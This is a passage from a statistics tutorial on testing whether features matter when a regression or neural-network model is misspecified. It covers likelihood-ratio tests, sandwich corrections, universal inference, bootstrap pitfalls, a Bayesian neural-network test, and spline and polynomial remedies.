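If p counts only the features, the denominator is n − p − 1. LR rises with the size of t, so the two tests differ only in their cut-offs. With 100 observations and three coefficients, LR passes its cut-off of 3.84 when the size of t passes 1.95, while the exact cut-off for t is 1.98. If the model is correct, the likelihood-ratio test then rejects a true null hypothesis 5.4 percent of the time, rising to 7.5 percent with 20 observations.

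The test makes the same mistakes about relevance. In the house example, LR for the irrelevant windows grows by about 14 with every 100 days of data, while LR for the temperature averages about 1 however many days the analyst records.

### The closest model

When no version of the model is true, maximum likelihood still estimates something. Let g be the true density of the outcome given the features, and p_θ the density under the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from the truth:

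K(θ) = E[log g − log p_θ]

The average is over the true distribution. Only the second term involves θ, so the divergence is smallest where the expected log-likelihood is largest. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave general conditions under which the estimate converges to this closest θ. For the normal linear model, the closest coefficients are those of the best linear approximation, and the closest noise variance is E[δ²], where δ is the population residual. In the house example, the true noise variance is 16, but E[δ²] is 18.8 because δ includes the nonlinearity as well as the noise.

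But the cut-off of 3.84 is no longer reliable. The score is the slope of log p_θ with respect to θ for one observation. Wilks' theorem assumes that the variance of the score, J, equals the average curvature, H. In a correct model they are equal because every density p_θ integrates to 1. Differentiating that identity twice shows that the squared score plus the derivative of the score averages zero under p_θ, which means J = H. If the data come from g instead, the average is over a different distribution and need not be zero.

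The large-sample variance of θ̂ is J/(nH²), which is the sandwich formula again. It reduces to 1/(nH) only if J = H. Substituting it into LR ≈ nHθ̂² gives

LR ≈ (J/H)·Z², where Z is standard normal

For a coefficient in the normal linear model, J is E[R_j²δ²]/E[δ²]² and H is E[R_j²]/E[δ²]. J/H is therefore the variance ratio V_j, which also determines the error rate of the classical t-test.

If the analyst tests q coefficients at once, the limit is a weighted sum of q independent chi-squared variables, w₁Z₁² + … + w_qZ_q². The weights are the eigenvalues of the product of the q estimates' true covariance matrix and the inverse of the classical one. John Kent derived this limit in 1982. Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) covers the general case, in which either or both models may be wrong. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are equally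 close to the truth. When one model contains the other, this means the extra coefficients are zero in the version of the larger model closest to the truth.

For example, let X be standard normal and let Y = X² plus independent noise with variance 2. The population slope is zero. The nonlinearity and the noise both have variance 2, and their variance ratios are 5 and 1, so V is the average of the two ratios, 3. LR therefore behaves like 3Z², which exceeds 3.84 when Z is beyond ±1.13, or in 26 percent of samples. The correct cut-off would be 3 × 3.84 = 11.5.

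The test rejects the smaller model in about 26 percent of samples, however large the samples are. One could defend these rejections, because the smaller model wrongly assumes that Y is normal with a constant mean. But as a check on that model, the test misses an obvious parabola in about three samples out of four.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has no separate noise variance to get wrong, because the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome follows from its average. Only errors in the fitted probabilities can make J and H differ. Let π(x) be the probability in the closest logistic model and μ(x) the true one. The average squared residual at x is μ(1 − μ) + (μ − π)², while the model implies π(1 − π). The difference is

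(μ − π)(1 − 2π)

An error in the fitted probability π therefore doesn't affect the test's weight where π is one half, and affects it most where π is close to 0 or 1. If every fitted probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, the weight for one coefficient must be between 0.25 and 4.

Suppose the electricity supplier adds a surcharge on days of very high use. The household pays it on 30 percent of cold and hot days and never on mild ones, whether the windows are open or shut. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the surcharge on temperature and windows. In the closest model, temperature has a coefficient of zero, and the probability of a surcharge is 30 percent with the windows shut and 10 percent with them open.

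For the temperature, J is 0.147 and H is 0.12, so the weight is 1.22. The test therefore rejects β₁ = 0 in 7.6 percent of large samples. For the windows, the coefficient is 1.35 on the log-odds scale, and LR is typically about 6.5 after 100 days and 65 after 1,000. So she would again usually miss the relevant feature and find the irrelevant one significant.

The weight can also fall below 1. If the surcharge applied on 40 percent of mild days and 10 percent of other days, and she used temperature alone, the weight would be 0.625 and the rejection rate would be 1.3 percent. In these examples, using the wrong cut-off matters much less than testing the wrong hypothesis.

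### Neural networks

With a neural network, the chi-squared distribution can fail even if the model is correct. Take a network with one feature and one hidden unit:

μ(x) = b + a·tanh(wx)

If X is irrelevant, either a is zero and w can be anything, or w is zero and a can be anything. The data can't identify the free parameter, so the log-likelihood has a ridge instead of a single peak. The parabola that Wilks' theorem relies on is then no longer a good approximation.

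For any fixed w, testing a = 0 is an ordinary test of one coefficient. But training chooses the w that fits best. If it chose among ten curves with uncorrelated outputs, the best curve's likelihood-ratio statistic would exceed 3.84, the usual 5 percent cutoff, in about 40 percent of samples (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even when a = 0. Training a real network involves a continuum of correlated curves, so the false-positive rate depends on the architecture, the features and any limits on the weights.

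Counting parameters does not solve this. Adding a feature to a network with 25 hidden units adds 25 weights, which would give a cut-off of 37.7. That cut-off requires the data to identify every weight in the smaller network, and they don't if the network has more units than necessary. Training also often stops early or penalizes large weights, so the fitted network does not maximize the likelihood, and the larger network can even fit worse than the smaller one. Horel and Giesecke's test avoids the identification problem because its null hypothesis is about the function's slope, not individual weights.

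Statisticians have studied the same difficulty in mixture models, which combine several simple distributions. In *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023) fit a mixture of two geometric distributions to counts from a different distribution. A single geometric distribution approximates these counts so well that both components of the closest mixture have the same parameter, and the mixing share can take any value. The information matrix is then singular, so even a confidence set based on the sandwich estimator is meaningless.

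Limits on a parameter's range cause another kind of failure. If the analyst allows only non-negative coefficients, the estimate for a feature with a true coefficient of zero is exactly zero in about half of all samples, and so is LR. LR therefore exceeds 3.84 in only 2.5 percent of samples. *Asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic with inequality-constrained nuisance parameters* (2026) derives approximate distributions for models with several such limits. These approximations are most accurate when the tested parameters carry information that the other parameters can't account for.

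### Correcting the cut-off

When the data do identify the parameters, the simplest correction is to divide LR by an estimate of its weight. In the Los Angeles homelessness regression, LR for industrial use is 8.0, which gives a p-value of 0.005. Dividing by the estimated weight, a variance ratio of 3.29, lowers LR to 2.4 and raises the p-value to 0.12.

With several coefficients, the usual version divides LR by the average weight, which corrects the statistic's mean but not the shape of its distribution. Suppose the analyst in the parabola example adds a second standard normal feature, independent of X and of the outcome, and tests both coefficients together. The weights are then 3 and 1.

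| Test at the 5 percent level | One coefficient (weight 3) | Two coefficients (weights 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected LR | 26% | 22% |
| LR divided by the average weight | 5% | 6% |
| Robust Wald test | 5% | 5% |

The robust Wald test multiplies the estimated coefficients by the inverse of their sandwich covariance matrix and then by the coefficients again. For one coefficient, this is the square of the sandwich t-value. The statistic has the correct chi-squared limit for any number of coefficients, but it is imprecise in small samples because the sandwich estimator is. Gao and Ding prove that, for a broad class of estimators including maximum likelihood, the sandwich matrix is accurate with random features and too large with fixed ones, as it is for least squares.

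A robust score test requires fitting only the smaller model. The analyst measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as the tested coefficient moves away from zero, and compares that slope with its variability in the data. *A General Theory of Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Regions* (2014) extends this approach to misspecified models with very many features.

All three repairs test whether the coefficient is zero in the closest model. They can correct the error rate for that hypothesis, but they still can't detect the temperature and will still flag the windows.

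### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, avoid the chi-squared distribution altogether. Their split likelihood-ratio test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Fit the larger model to the first part by any method.
3. Fit the smaller model to the second part by maximum likelihood.
4. Compute the likelihood of the second part under each fit, and reject the smaller model if the ratio exceeds 1/0.05 = 20.

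The proof starts by fixing the first part of the data, which makes the larger model's fit a fixed density. When we divide it by the true density and average over data drawn from that density, the true density cancels, leaving an integral that is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 20 at most 5 percent of the time. If the smaller model is true, its maximum likelihood fit has at least as high a likelihood as the true density, so using it in the denominator can only lower the ratio. The proof doesn't require a large sample, a parabolic log-likelihood or identified parameters, so the larger model can be a neural network.

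The drawback is that the test has less power. For the mean of a normal variable with known variance, the formula that Wasserman and colleagues derive implies a confidence interval about twice as wide as the usual one, so matching the usual width would take about four times as much data. In their simulation of a mixture model with 200 observations, the test almost never rejected a true null hypothesis, although its nominal size was 10 percent, and it had less power than a bootstrap test.

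The guarantee also requires the smaller model to be true. In the house example, the model without the windows is false because it is linear in temperature. With 1,000 days split in half, the logarithm of the ratio would typically be about 30, well above the cut-off of log 20 ≈ 3. Universal inference would therefore almost certainly flag the windows.

The method also does not always have the right error rate for the closest model. Wasserman and colleagues prove that it does for convex classes of densities, in which a mixture of any two members is also a member. Normal linear regressions do not form such a class. Park and colleagues give a simple example in which the method fails. A coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, and the model allows only probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The closest model is 3/4, but in about half of samples the first part of the data fits 1/4 better. In about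 half of those samples, the second part also fits 1/4 better, by enough to reject 3/4, so the error rate approaches 25 percent. Park and colleagues propose replacing the likelihood ratio with comparisons based on more stable measures of distance.

*On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (Takatsu, 2025) connects the error rate to the variance ratio. If the model is correct, a nominal 95 percent confidence set covers the truth at least 99.28 percent of the time in large samples. If the model is misspecified, the set can cover the closest parameter more than, less than or exactly 95 percent of the time. For a model with one coefficient, the paper's bound implies that the error rate stays below 5 percent if the variance ratio is below about 2.2. At higher ratios, the error rate may exceed 5 percent.

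His main simulation used a correct linear function with five features but set the noise standard deviation to 0.1 when it was 1. Coverage stayed below 95 percent even with 5,000 observations. This is a severe test, since the true noise variance was 100 times the assumed variance, a ratio about 30 times the largest estimate in the Los Angeles data.

Takatsu repairs the method by giving up the finite-sample guarantee. For linear regression, he fits coefficients on the first part of the data, then compares their squared error with that of a candidate set of coefficients on each observation in the second part. He divides the average difference by its standard error and uses a cut-off from the normal distribution. A correction removes a bias that makes the test too cautious. With it, coverage was close to 95 percent when the sample was much larger than the number of features. The confidence set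 still describes the best linear approximation to the true function.

*E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) considers a version of the split test for generalized linear models that avoids splitting the data by averaging the larger model's likelihood over a prior distribution. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses the split test to check whether a proposed mean function is correct, which an analyst might want to know before interpreting any coefficient.

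She could also try to make the smaller model true by letting it contain every smooth function of the other features. But the test uses the maximum likelihood over that class on the second part of the data. If the class can fit every observation exactly, the estimated noise variance falls to zero, the smaller model's likelihood becomes infinite, and the test never rejects.

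## Does the bootstrap solve the problem?

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies from one sample to the next. This estimate can replace a faulty standard error, but the hypothesis the analyst tests depends on the statistic she chooses. If she bootstraps a regression coefficient, she still tests whether β_j is zero, so she will miss the temperature and flag the windows.

In the house example, the middle 95 percent of the resampled coefficients would run from about −0.8 to 1.2 for temperature and from 1.6 to 5.0 for windows. The t-tests lead to the same conclusions.

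Suppose she uses the same resamples to compute two other statistics. The first is the average use on cold and hot days minus the average on mild days, among days with open windows. It would typically be 5 kWh, with an interval from about 2.6 to 7.4. The second is the average use with shut windows minus the average with open ones, among cold and hot days. It would typically be close to zero, with an interval extending about 2.2 kWh on either side. These statistics lead to the right conclusion about both features, but she would think of computing them only if she already suspected that use falls and then rises with temperature.

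### Three ways to resample

Freedman and Peters (1984) describe the bootstrap as a way to use the data at hand to assess the variability of an estimate. There are three common ways to resample in regression.

In the residual bootstrap, she

1. fits the regression and records each observation's fitted value and residual;
2. keeps the features and fitted values as they are;
3. adds to each fitted value a residual drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole dataset;
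4. refits the regression to these new outcomes.

In the pairs bootstrap, the analyst draws observations with replacement, keeping each outcome with its own features, until the new dataset is as large as the original. She then refits the regression.

In the wild bootstrap, she keeps the features and fitted values, as in the residual bootstrap, but each observation keeps its own residual. She multiplies that residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 chosen by a coin flip, adds the result to the fitted value and refits the model.

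Whichever version she uses, she repeats it thousands of times. The standard deviation of the refitted coefficients is the bootstrap standard error.

### Why the residual bootstrap repeats the classical error

In the earlier example of Y = X², with no noise and X uniform between 0 and 1, the residuals from the best-fitting line are largest at the ends of the range, at about 0.17. This makes the estimated slope vary more across samples than the classical formula predicts.

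The residual bootstrap reassigns these residuals to observations at random. An observation in the middle is as likely to receive a residual of 0.17 as one at the end, so the large residuals no longer fall mainly where they affect the slope most. The wild bootstrap keeps each residual at its own observation but randomly flips its sign. At X = 0, for example, the fitted value is −1/6 and the residual is 1/6, so the new outcome is either 0 or −1/3. In the pairs bootstrap every point stays on the parabola, and the slope varies because each resample contains a different selection of points.

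This also follows from the formulas. As before, let e_i be the residual of observation i and R_i the part of its X_j value that the other features do not linearly predict. In the residual and wild bootstraps, the refitted coefficient differs from the original estimate by ΣR_ie*_i / ΣR_i², where e*_i is the new residual.

In the residual bootstrap, every e*_i has the same variance, the average squared residual. The bootstrap variance is therefore

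(Σe_i²/n) / ΣR_i²

which is the classical formula except that it divides by n instead of n − p. In the wild bootstrap, e*_i has variance e_i², which gives

ΣR_i²e_i² / (ΣR_i²)²

This is the basic sandwich formula. With 100 observations from the parabola, the residual bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.026 for the slope, while the wild and pairs bootstraps give the correct value of about 0.032. A nominal 5 percent test based on the residual bootstrap would reject the true slope in about 12 percent of large samples, as the classical t-test does.

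Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, worked out when two forms of the bootstrap are valid. Resampling residuals makes sense when the features are fixed and the errors are independent draws from a single distribution. When the analyst instead samples people or households at random, the errors may be related to the features. Resampling residuals then "obliterates the dependence", so she has to resample whole observations.

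Freedman proved that the pairs bootstrap is valid in large samples in the second setting. He noted with some surprise that the proof did not require the errors to average zero at each value of the features. A linear model's errors violate that condition when the true function is nonlinear.

Buja and colleagues found a closer connection between the pairs bootstrap and the sandwich estimator. Suppose the analyst draws M observations from her fixed dataset of n, and lets M grow. Her dataset is then the population she is sampling from. For large M, the variance of the refitted coefficients follows the large-sample formula for that population, which is the sandwich estimator because every expectation in it is an average over the data. The usual pairs bootstrap, with M = n, gives a similar answer plus some simulation error.

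A regression on homelessness in Los Angeles used 100,000 bootstrap resamples. The standard error of the coefficient on industrial use was 0.577 with the pairs bootstrap, 0.592 with the sandwich estimator and 0.321 with the classical formula. The bootstrap and sandwich standard errors differed by less than 6 percent for every feature.

The pairs bootstrap also works for other regression models. Berk and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to relate the number of charges against each of 10,000 arrested people to their age, sex and criminal history. The coefficient on age at first charge was 0.0028, with a conventional standard error of 0.0009 and a p-value of 0.0012. The standard error rose to 0.0022 with the pairs bootstrap and 0.0021 with the sandwich, for a p-value of 0.19.

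That change is probably due mainly to the large variance of the counts rather than to curvature. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the number of charges had a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 5.5, so its variance was about six times its mean. This excess variance alone would make the conventional standard errors too small by a factor of about 2.5, close to the factor found here.

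### Small samples and many features

The pairs bootstrap can break down when a feature rarely varies. If a feature equals 1 for only three of 100 observations, about 5 percent of resamples will contain none of the three, and the regression can't estimate the feature's coefficient from them. Kuchibhotla and colleagues avoid this by keeping the matrix X′X from the original data and multiplying the scores, which are the products of features and residuals, by random numbers. For least squares, this is equivalent to the wild bootstrap.

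A large number of features causes problems for all three versions. Suppose a correct linear model has 50 coefficients and the analyst has 100 observations. Least squares fits the data so closely that the residuals have only about half the variance of the noise. Unless the analyst rescales the residuals, the residual and wild bootstraps give standard errors about 0.7 times the correct size. The pairs bootstrap gives standard errors that are far too large, because a resample of 100 contains only about 63 distinct observations, hardly more than the number of coefficients, and the refitted coefficients vary too much. *Bootstrap and Wild Bootstrap for High Dimensional Linear Models* (Mammen, 1993) compares two bootstrap methods with the normal approximation in models where the number of coefficients grows with the sample size.

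With few features and a moderate sample, the bootstrap can be more accurate than a sandwich t-test. Buja and colleagues mention bootstrap intervals whose errors shrink faster than usual as the sample grows, as do Berk and colleagues. One approach is to bootstrap the t-value. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the original estimate from the refitted coefficient and divides the difference by that resample's standard error. She then uses the percentiles of these ratios as cut-offs instead of ±1.96. Berk and colleagues also suggest plotting the refitted coefficients against a normal distribution to check whether the normal approximation is reasonable.

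These refinements improve the error rate when testing β_j = 0. Detecting a relevant feature whose coefficient is zero requires a different statistic, and many people turn to flexible models such as neural networks to get one.

### Scores that cannot be negative

A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so analysts summarize a feature's role with an importance score, such as Horel and Giesecke's average squared slope. These scores usually cannot be negative, which makes them hard to bootstrap.

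The bootstrap test flags a feature as relevant if zero lies outside the middle 95 percent of the resampled values. This works for a coefficient, because its resampled values can fall on either side of zero. But an average squared slope is positive in every resample, even for an irrelevant feature, so the interval never contains zero and the test flags every irrelevant feature.

Another approach is to divide the mean of the resampled scores by their standard deviation and compare the ratio with 1.96. How badly this fails depends on how many noisy quantities the score combines. Suppose the score is the sum of K squared coefficients,

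S = b₁² + … + b_K²

The feature is irrelevant, so each b_k is pure noise, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance s². In a resample, each coefficient varies around its estimate b_k, not around its true value of zero. It equals b_k + sZ_k, where Z_k is standard normal. The resampled score therefore includes noise twice, once from the original sample and once from the resampling:

- its mean is Σb_k² + Ks², which averages 2Ks² over samples;
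- its variance is 4s²Σb_k² + 2Ks⁴, which averages 6Ks⁴.

The typical ratio is 2K/√(6K), or about 0.8√K, which exceeds 1.96 once K reaches 6. The table shows how often the test would flag the irrelevant feature.

| Number of noise terms K | Typical ratio | Samples in which the test flags the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 8 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 25 | 4.1 | 100% |

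The test almost never makes a false rejection with one term, but it always does with eight or more, because the ratio then cannot fall below 2. More data does not help, since s cancels out of the ratio. Using the original score instead of the resampled mean would halve the typical ratio, which would then pass 1.96 at K = 24.

For a sum of squares, the analyst can fix this by subtracting the original estimate b_k from each coefficient b*_k refitted to resampled data. The sum of the squared differences, (b*_k − b_k)², shows how large the score would be if every true coefficient were zero. She rejects the hypothesis that they are all zero if the original score exceeds the 95th percentile of these sums. The same idea could work for a network's slopes only if refitting the network to resampled data reproduces the errors of the original fit, which is hard to check.

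The likelihood-ratio statistic cannot be negative. If the analyst recomputes it in each resample and uses the share of new values above the original as a p-value, that share is always at least about half, so she never rejects the null hypothesis. She should test in each resample whether the coefficient equals its original estimate. With the pairs bootstrap, this also corrects the cut-off for nonlinearity.

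Another mistake is to fit the model once and resample only the observations over which the score is averaged. Suppose a linear regression gives an irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.02. The fitted slope is 0.02 at every observation, so its average is 0.02 in every resample. The standard deviation of that average is zero, which makes the feature look infinitely significant. To capture the uncertainty in the fitted model, the analyst has to refit it to every resample.

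### Three tests on the eight-feature function

In *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the t-test, the likelihood-ratio test and the bootstrap with their new test. They used Horel and Giesecke's eight-feature function, in which six relevant features have population coefficients of zero, but raised the noise variance from 0.0001 to 1. The p-values were as follows.

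| Feature | Term in μ | Bootstrap | Likelihood-ratio test | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁² | < 0.001 | 0.696 | 0.442 |
| X₂ | X₂X₃ | < 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.592 |
| X₃ | X₂X₃ | < 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.598 |
| X₄ | cos(X₄) | 0.027 | 0.813 | 0.838 |
| X₅ | exp(X₅X₆) | < 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.604 |
| X₆ | exp(X₅X₆) | < 0.001 | 0.361 | 0.559 |
| X₇ | 0.1X₇ | < 0.001 | 0.318 | < 0.001 |
| X₈ | none | 0.383 | 0.049 | 0.922 |

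At the 5 percent level, the bootstrap classified every feature correctly. The t-test flagged only X₇, the one feature with a nonzero coefficient, and the likelihood-ratio test flagged only X₈, the one irrelevant feature. Liu and colleagues conclude that, of the three classical tests, only the bootstrap identifies the significance of all the features. They suggest that the other two rely on overly strong assumptions about the function.

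The t-test results match the theory's predictions. But the table has only one p-value per feature and test, so we can learn little about error rates from it. Even a test with the correct size would give an irrelevant feature a p-value below 0.05 in about 1 in 20 datasets.

### A hundred features, half of them irrelevant

Liu and colleagues' larger experiment gives a better idea of the error rates. They drew 100 independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and used a neural network with random weights as the true function. They set the weights of the last 50 features to zero, which made those features irrelevant, and added noise with variance 0.01.

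Datasets 1 and 2 had 10,000 observations each. The true network had three hidden layers, with 20 units per layer for Dataset 1 and 16 for Dataset 2. Dataset 3 was a tenth of Dataset 2, or 1,000 observations.

They reported precision, the share of flagged features that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant features that the test flags. On Dataset 1, the bootstrap had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.98, so it found 49 of the 50 relevant features but also flagged about 42 of the 50 irrelevant ones. The table converts all the results into counts this way. Its last column shows the new test, which Liu and colleagues ran in four versions.

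| Dataset | Flagged features | Bootstrap | Likelihood-ratio test | t-test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | relevant (of 50) | 49 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
| 1 | irrelevant (of 50) | 42 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | relevant | 49 | 33 | 43 | 50 |
| 2 | irrelevant | 40 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | relevant | 50 | 27 | 27 | 40–45 |
| 3 | irrelevant | 48 | 4 | 3 | 7–11 |

The bootstrap, which had looked best on the eight-feature function, flagged nearly every feature in the three 100-feature datasets. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.68. These are only slightly above the 0.67 an analyst would score by flagging all 100 features without looking at the data.

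The t-test did much better, with F1 scores of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.68. A random network is unlikely to be symmetric, so most of its relevant features have some linear trend that the t-test can detect. The 50 irrelevant features are independent of all the others, so their population coefficients are zero and their variance ratios are 1. A t-test at the 5 percent level should flag two or three of them, and it flagged two, four and three.

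### A test based on a Bayesian network

The new test uses a Bayesian neural network. Ordinary training gives each weight in a network a single value. Bayesian training gives it a probability distribution, which starts from a prior and narrows as the data favour some values over others. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. The test then has five steps:

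1. Draw many sets of weights from the fitted distributions. Each set defines a slightly different function.
2. For one observation, compute the slope of each function with respect to X_j.
3. Estimate the probability density of these slopes.
4. Find the share of the slopes at which the density is no higher than it is at zero. This share is the evidence that X_j does not matter for that observation.
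5. Repeat this for every observation and take the median evidence.

When the slopes follow a bell-shaped distribution, the evidence equals the two-sided p-value obtained by dividing the mean slope by the standard deviation of the slopes. For example, the evidence is about 0.05 if the slopes at an observation have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and close to 1 if they are centred on zero.

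This design avoids both cancellation and the problem with non-negative scores. The slope at a single observation can be positive or negative, so its distribution can include zero. Because the test measures the evidence at each observation before combining it, a positive slope in one place cannot offset a negative slope in another. For example, the slope of cos(X₄) is close to zero only near X₄ = 0, and Liu and colleagues found that the evidence was closer to 1 there. The other three versions of the test replace the slope with other measures of how much a feature contributes to a prediction.

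On Datasets 1 and 2, all four versions classified all 100 features correctly. On Dataset 3, their F1 scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.85, well above the t-test's 0.68, because they found many more of the relevant features. But they also flagged 7 to 11 of the 50 irrelevant features, a false rejection rate of 14 to 22 percent, compared with 6 percent for the t-test.

The method does not guarantee that this rate stays at 5 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the evidence for an irrelevant feature approaches 1 as the sample grows, but their proof does not establish how often the evidence will fall below a given cut-off at the analyst's sample size. The normal approximation adds to the uncertainty because it ignores correlations between the weights and can make the distribution of slopes too narrow.

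The main text does not state a cut-off, and the choice matters even on the eight-feature function. In the three versions reported there, the median evidence was between 0.62 and 0.64 for the irrelevant X₈, below 0.05 for the relevant X₁ to X₆, and between 0.20 and 0.28 for X₇, which is also relevant. A cut-off of 0.5 would classify all eight features correctly, but a cut-off of 0.05 would miss X₇, which the t-test detected easily.

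Because it uses the median, the test can also miss a feature that matters for fewer than half of the observations. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1 and affects the outcome only above 0.5. The slope is then zero for three quarters of the observations, so a network that learned the function well would give a median evidence close to 1. A t-test would still detect X in a large enough sample, because X affects the outcome in only one direction.

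The simulations also favour the method in two ways. First, the true function in the larger experiment was a neural network, and on Dataset 1 it had the same structure as the trained network. Second, all the features were independent, so the simulations do not cover the case where an irrelevant feature is correlated with relevant ones.

### Did the classical tests use the same model?

The t-test and likelihood-ratio columns cannot both come from the same linear regression, because the two tests would then give almost equal p-values for each feature in a large sample. For X₈, the t-test's p-value of 0.922 implies a likelihood-ratio p-value of about 0.92, but the table gives 0.049. For X₇, the p-value is below 0.001 for the t-test but 0.318 for the likelihood-ratio test. The tests also disagree in Dataset 2, where the t-test found 43 relevant features and the likelihood-ratio test found 33.

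The likelihood-ratio test may have compared two neural networks, since Liu and colleagues describe training one model with all the variables and another with fewer, and don't say that either is linear. If it did, the chi-squared distribution they used would not be reliable, because the data do not identify all of a network's weights.

It is even less clear which statistic they bootstrapped. In the main text, they say only that they drew repeated samples from the data, estimated the mean and variance of "the testing statistic", and carried out a Z-test. The instructions published with their code, *The code of AAAI'24 paper nFBST* (2024), list a separate script for each of the three classical tests but do not name the bootstrapped statistic either.

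The bootstrapped statistic was almost certainly not a coefficient from a linear regression. On the eight-feature function, the linear coefficients on X₁ to X₆ are all zero. If each test independently had a 5 percent chance of rejecting, all six would reject in about one in 64 million datasets. A bootstrap of linear coefficients should also have flagged only two or three irrelevant features in Dataset 1, but 42 were flagged.

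A non-negative importance score from a neural network would explain both results. It would detect the curved effects of X₁ to X₆ and tend to flag irrelevant features if it combined enough noise terms. In the larger experiment, each feature entered the trained network through 20 weights in the first layer alone. The p-value of 0.383 for X₈ does not rule out this explanation, because in a two-sided test it corresponds to a ratio of 0.87, close to the 0.8 that is typical of a score with a single noise term. But fitting the network once and resampling only the observations could also make irrelevant features look significant, as could a programming error.

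Applying the pairs bootstrap to a linear regression would give p-values close to those in the t-test column, so the bootstrap's success on the eight-feature function is not a reason to bootstrap a linear regression.

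## Does adding curves and interactions to the regression fix it?

If a straight line can't follow the true function, the obvious remedy is to add curved terms to the regression. In the house example, one is enough. The square of temperature is 1 on cold and hot days and 0 on mild ones, so average use is exactly 10 + 5X₁². Once the analyst adds X₁², its population coefficient is 5 and the coefficients on temperature and windows are both zero. With 100 days of data, a joint test of the two temperature terms would reject in about 97 percent of samples, and a test of the windows in about 5 percent. The model is still linear in its coefficients, so least squares and its tests work as before.

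But she had to know which term to add. The eight-feature function, where six relevant features have zero coefficients in a linear model, shows what happens as the list of terms grows.

| Terms in the regression | Number of terms | Share of the variance of μ explained | Relevant features with only zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 0.9% | X₁ to X₆ |
| Linear and squared | 16 | 33% | X₂ and X₃ |
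| Linear, squared and products of pairs | 44 | 99.3% | none |

Adding squared terms lets the regression detect X₁ and X₄, whose effects are X₁² and cos(X₄). The squared terms also weakly detect X₅ and X₆, because the average of exp(X₅X₆) over X₆ rises from 1 to 1.18 as X₅ moves away from zero in either direction. But the average of X₂X₃ over X₃ is zero at every value of X₂, so no curve in X₂ alone can detect that pair's effect, and the regression needs the product term X₂X₃.

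The 44 terms do so well because this function is nearly quadratic. If the outcome were X₁X₂X₃, with the same independent features, all 44 population coefficients would be zero.

### Splines and additive models

Polynomials are awkward for fitting an unknown curve because every observation affects the fit everywhere. Observations have a more local effect on a spline. A spline consists of separate polynomial pieces, usually cubic, that join smoothly at points called knots, as *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* explains. If the knots are fixed in advance, a spline adds only a few columns to the regression.

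Alternatively, the analyst can use many pieces and penalize wiggliness. Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, define such a spline as the function f that minimizes

Σ(y_i − f(x_i))² + λ∫f″(x)² dx

The second term is large when the slope changes quickly. A very large λ gives a straight line, and a λ close to zero gives a curve that passes very close to every point. Software usually chooses λ from the data.

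A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own smooth curve and adds the curves up:

μ(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + … + f_p(X_p)

A GAM would find X₁ and X₄ without the analyst having to guess the shapes of their effects. It would still miss X₂ and X₃ unless the analyst added a smooth surface for that pair.

### Testing a feature's terms together

A feature with several terms is irrelevant only if all of its coefficients are zero, so the analyst has to test them as a group. She fits the regression with and without the group and computes

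F = [(RSS without − RSS with)/q] / [RSS with/(n − p)]

where RSS is the residual sum of squares, q is the number of terms she dropped and p is the number of coefficients in the larger model. If the larger model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, F has an F distribution with q and n − p degrees of freedom. If she doubts either condition, she can use the robust Wald test with a sandwich covariance matrix. For penalized splines the degrees of freedom are less clear, and *Longitudinal modeling of age-dependent latent traits* (2021) refers to an approximate test by Simon Wood.

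Reading the t-values one at a time can mislead in both directions. Suppose Y = X plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, X is uniform between 9 and 11, and the regression contains X and X². The two terms have a correlation of 0.9997, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. With 100 observations, each term is significant in only about 5 percent of samples, while the joint test rejects almost every time. Subtracting 10 from X before squaring would make the linear term highly significant but would not change the joint test.

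But every term that includes an irrelevant feature adds another chance of a false rejection. In the 44-term regression, each feature appears in nine terms. If the analyst flagged a feature whenever any of its nine terms was significant, she would flag an irrelevant one in roughly 37 percent of samples.

A joint test of the curved terms alone assesses whether a feature's effect is nonlinear, not whether the feature matters. *Nonlinear association between gambling severity and retrospective gambling-related emotions* uses such a test to compare a spline with a straight line. A non-significant result from this kind of test is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant, because its effect could be linear.

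### Looking for curves the model missed

*Validation of Linear Regression Models* notes that many authors advise checking a linear model with a formal test before using it. A popular choice is RESET, a test by the econometrician James Ramsey. The analyst fits the model, adds powers of the fitted values, usually the square and the cube, and tests these new terms jointly. (Some versions use powers of the features instead.)

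RESET adds only two or three terms to the regression, however many features there are. But it tests for curvature mainly along the direction in which the fitted values vary. In the eight-feature function, with a million observations, that direction is almost exactly X₇, whose effect is linear. RESET would therefore reject this badly misspecified model in barely more than 5 percent of samples.

Comparing the line with a smoother catches more kinds of curve. Shalizi gives the steps:

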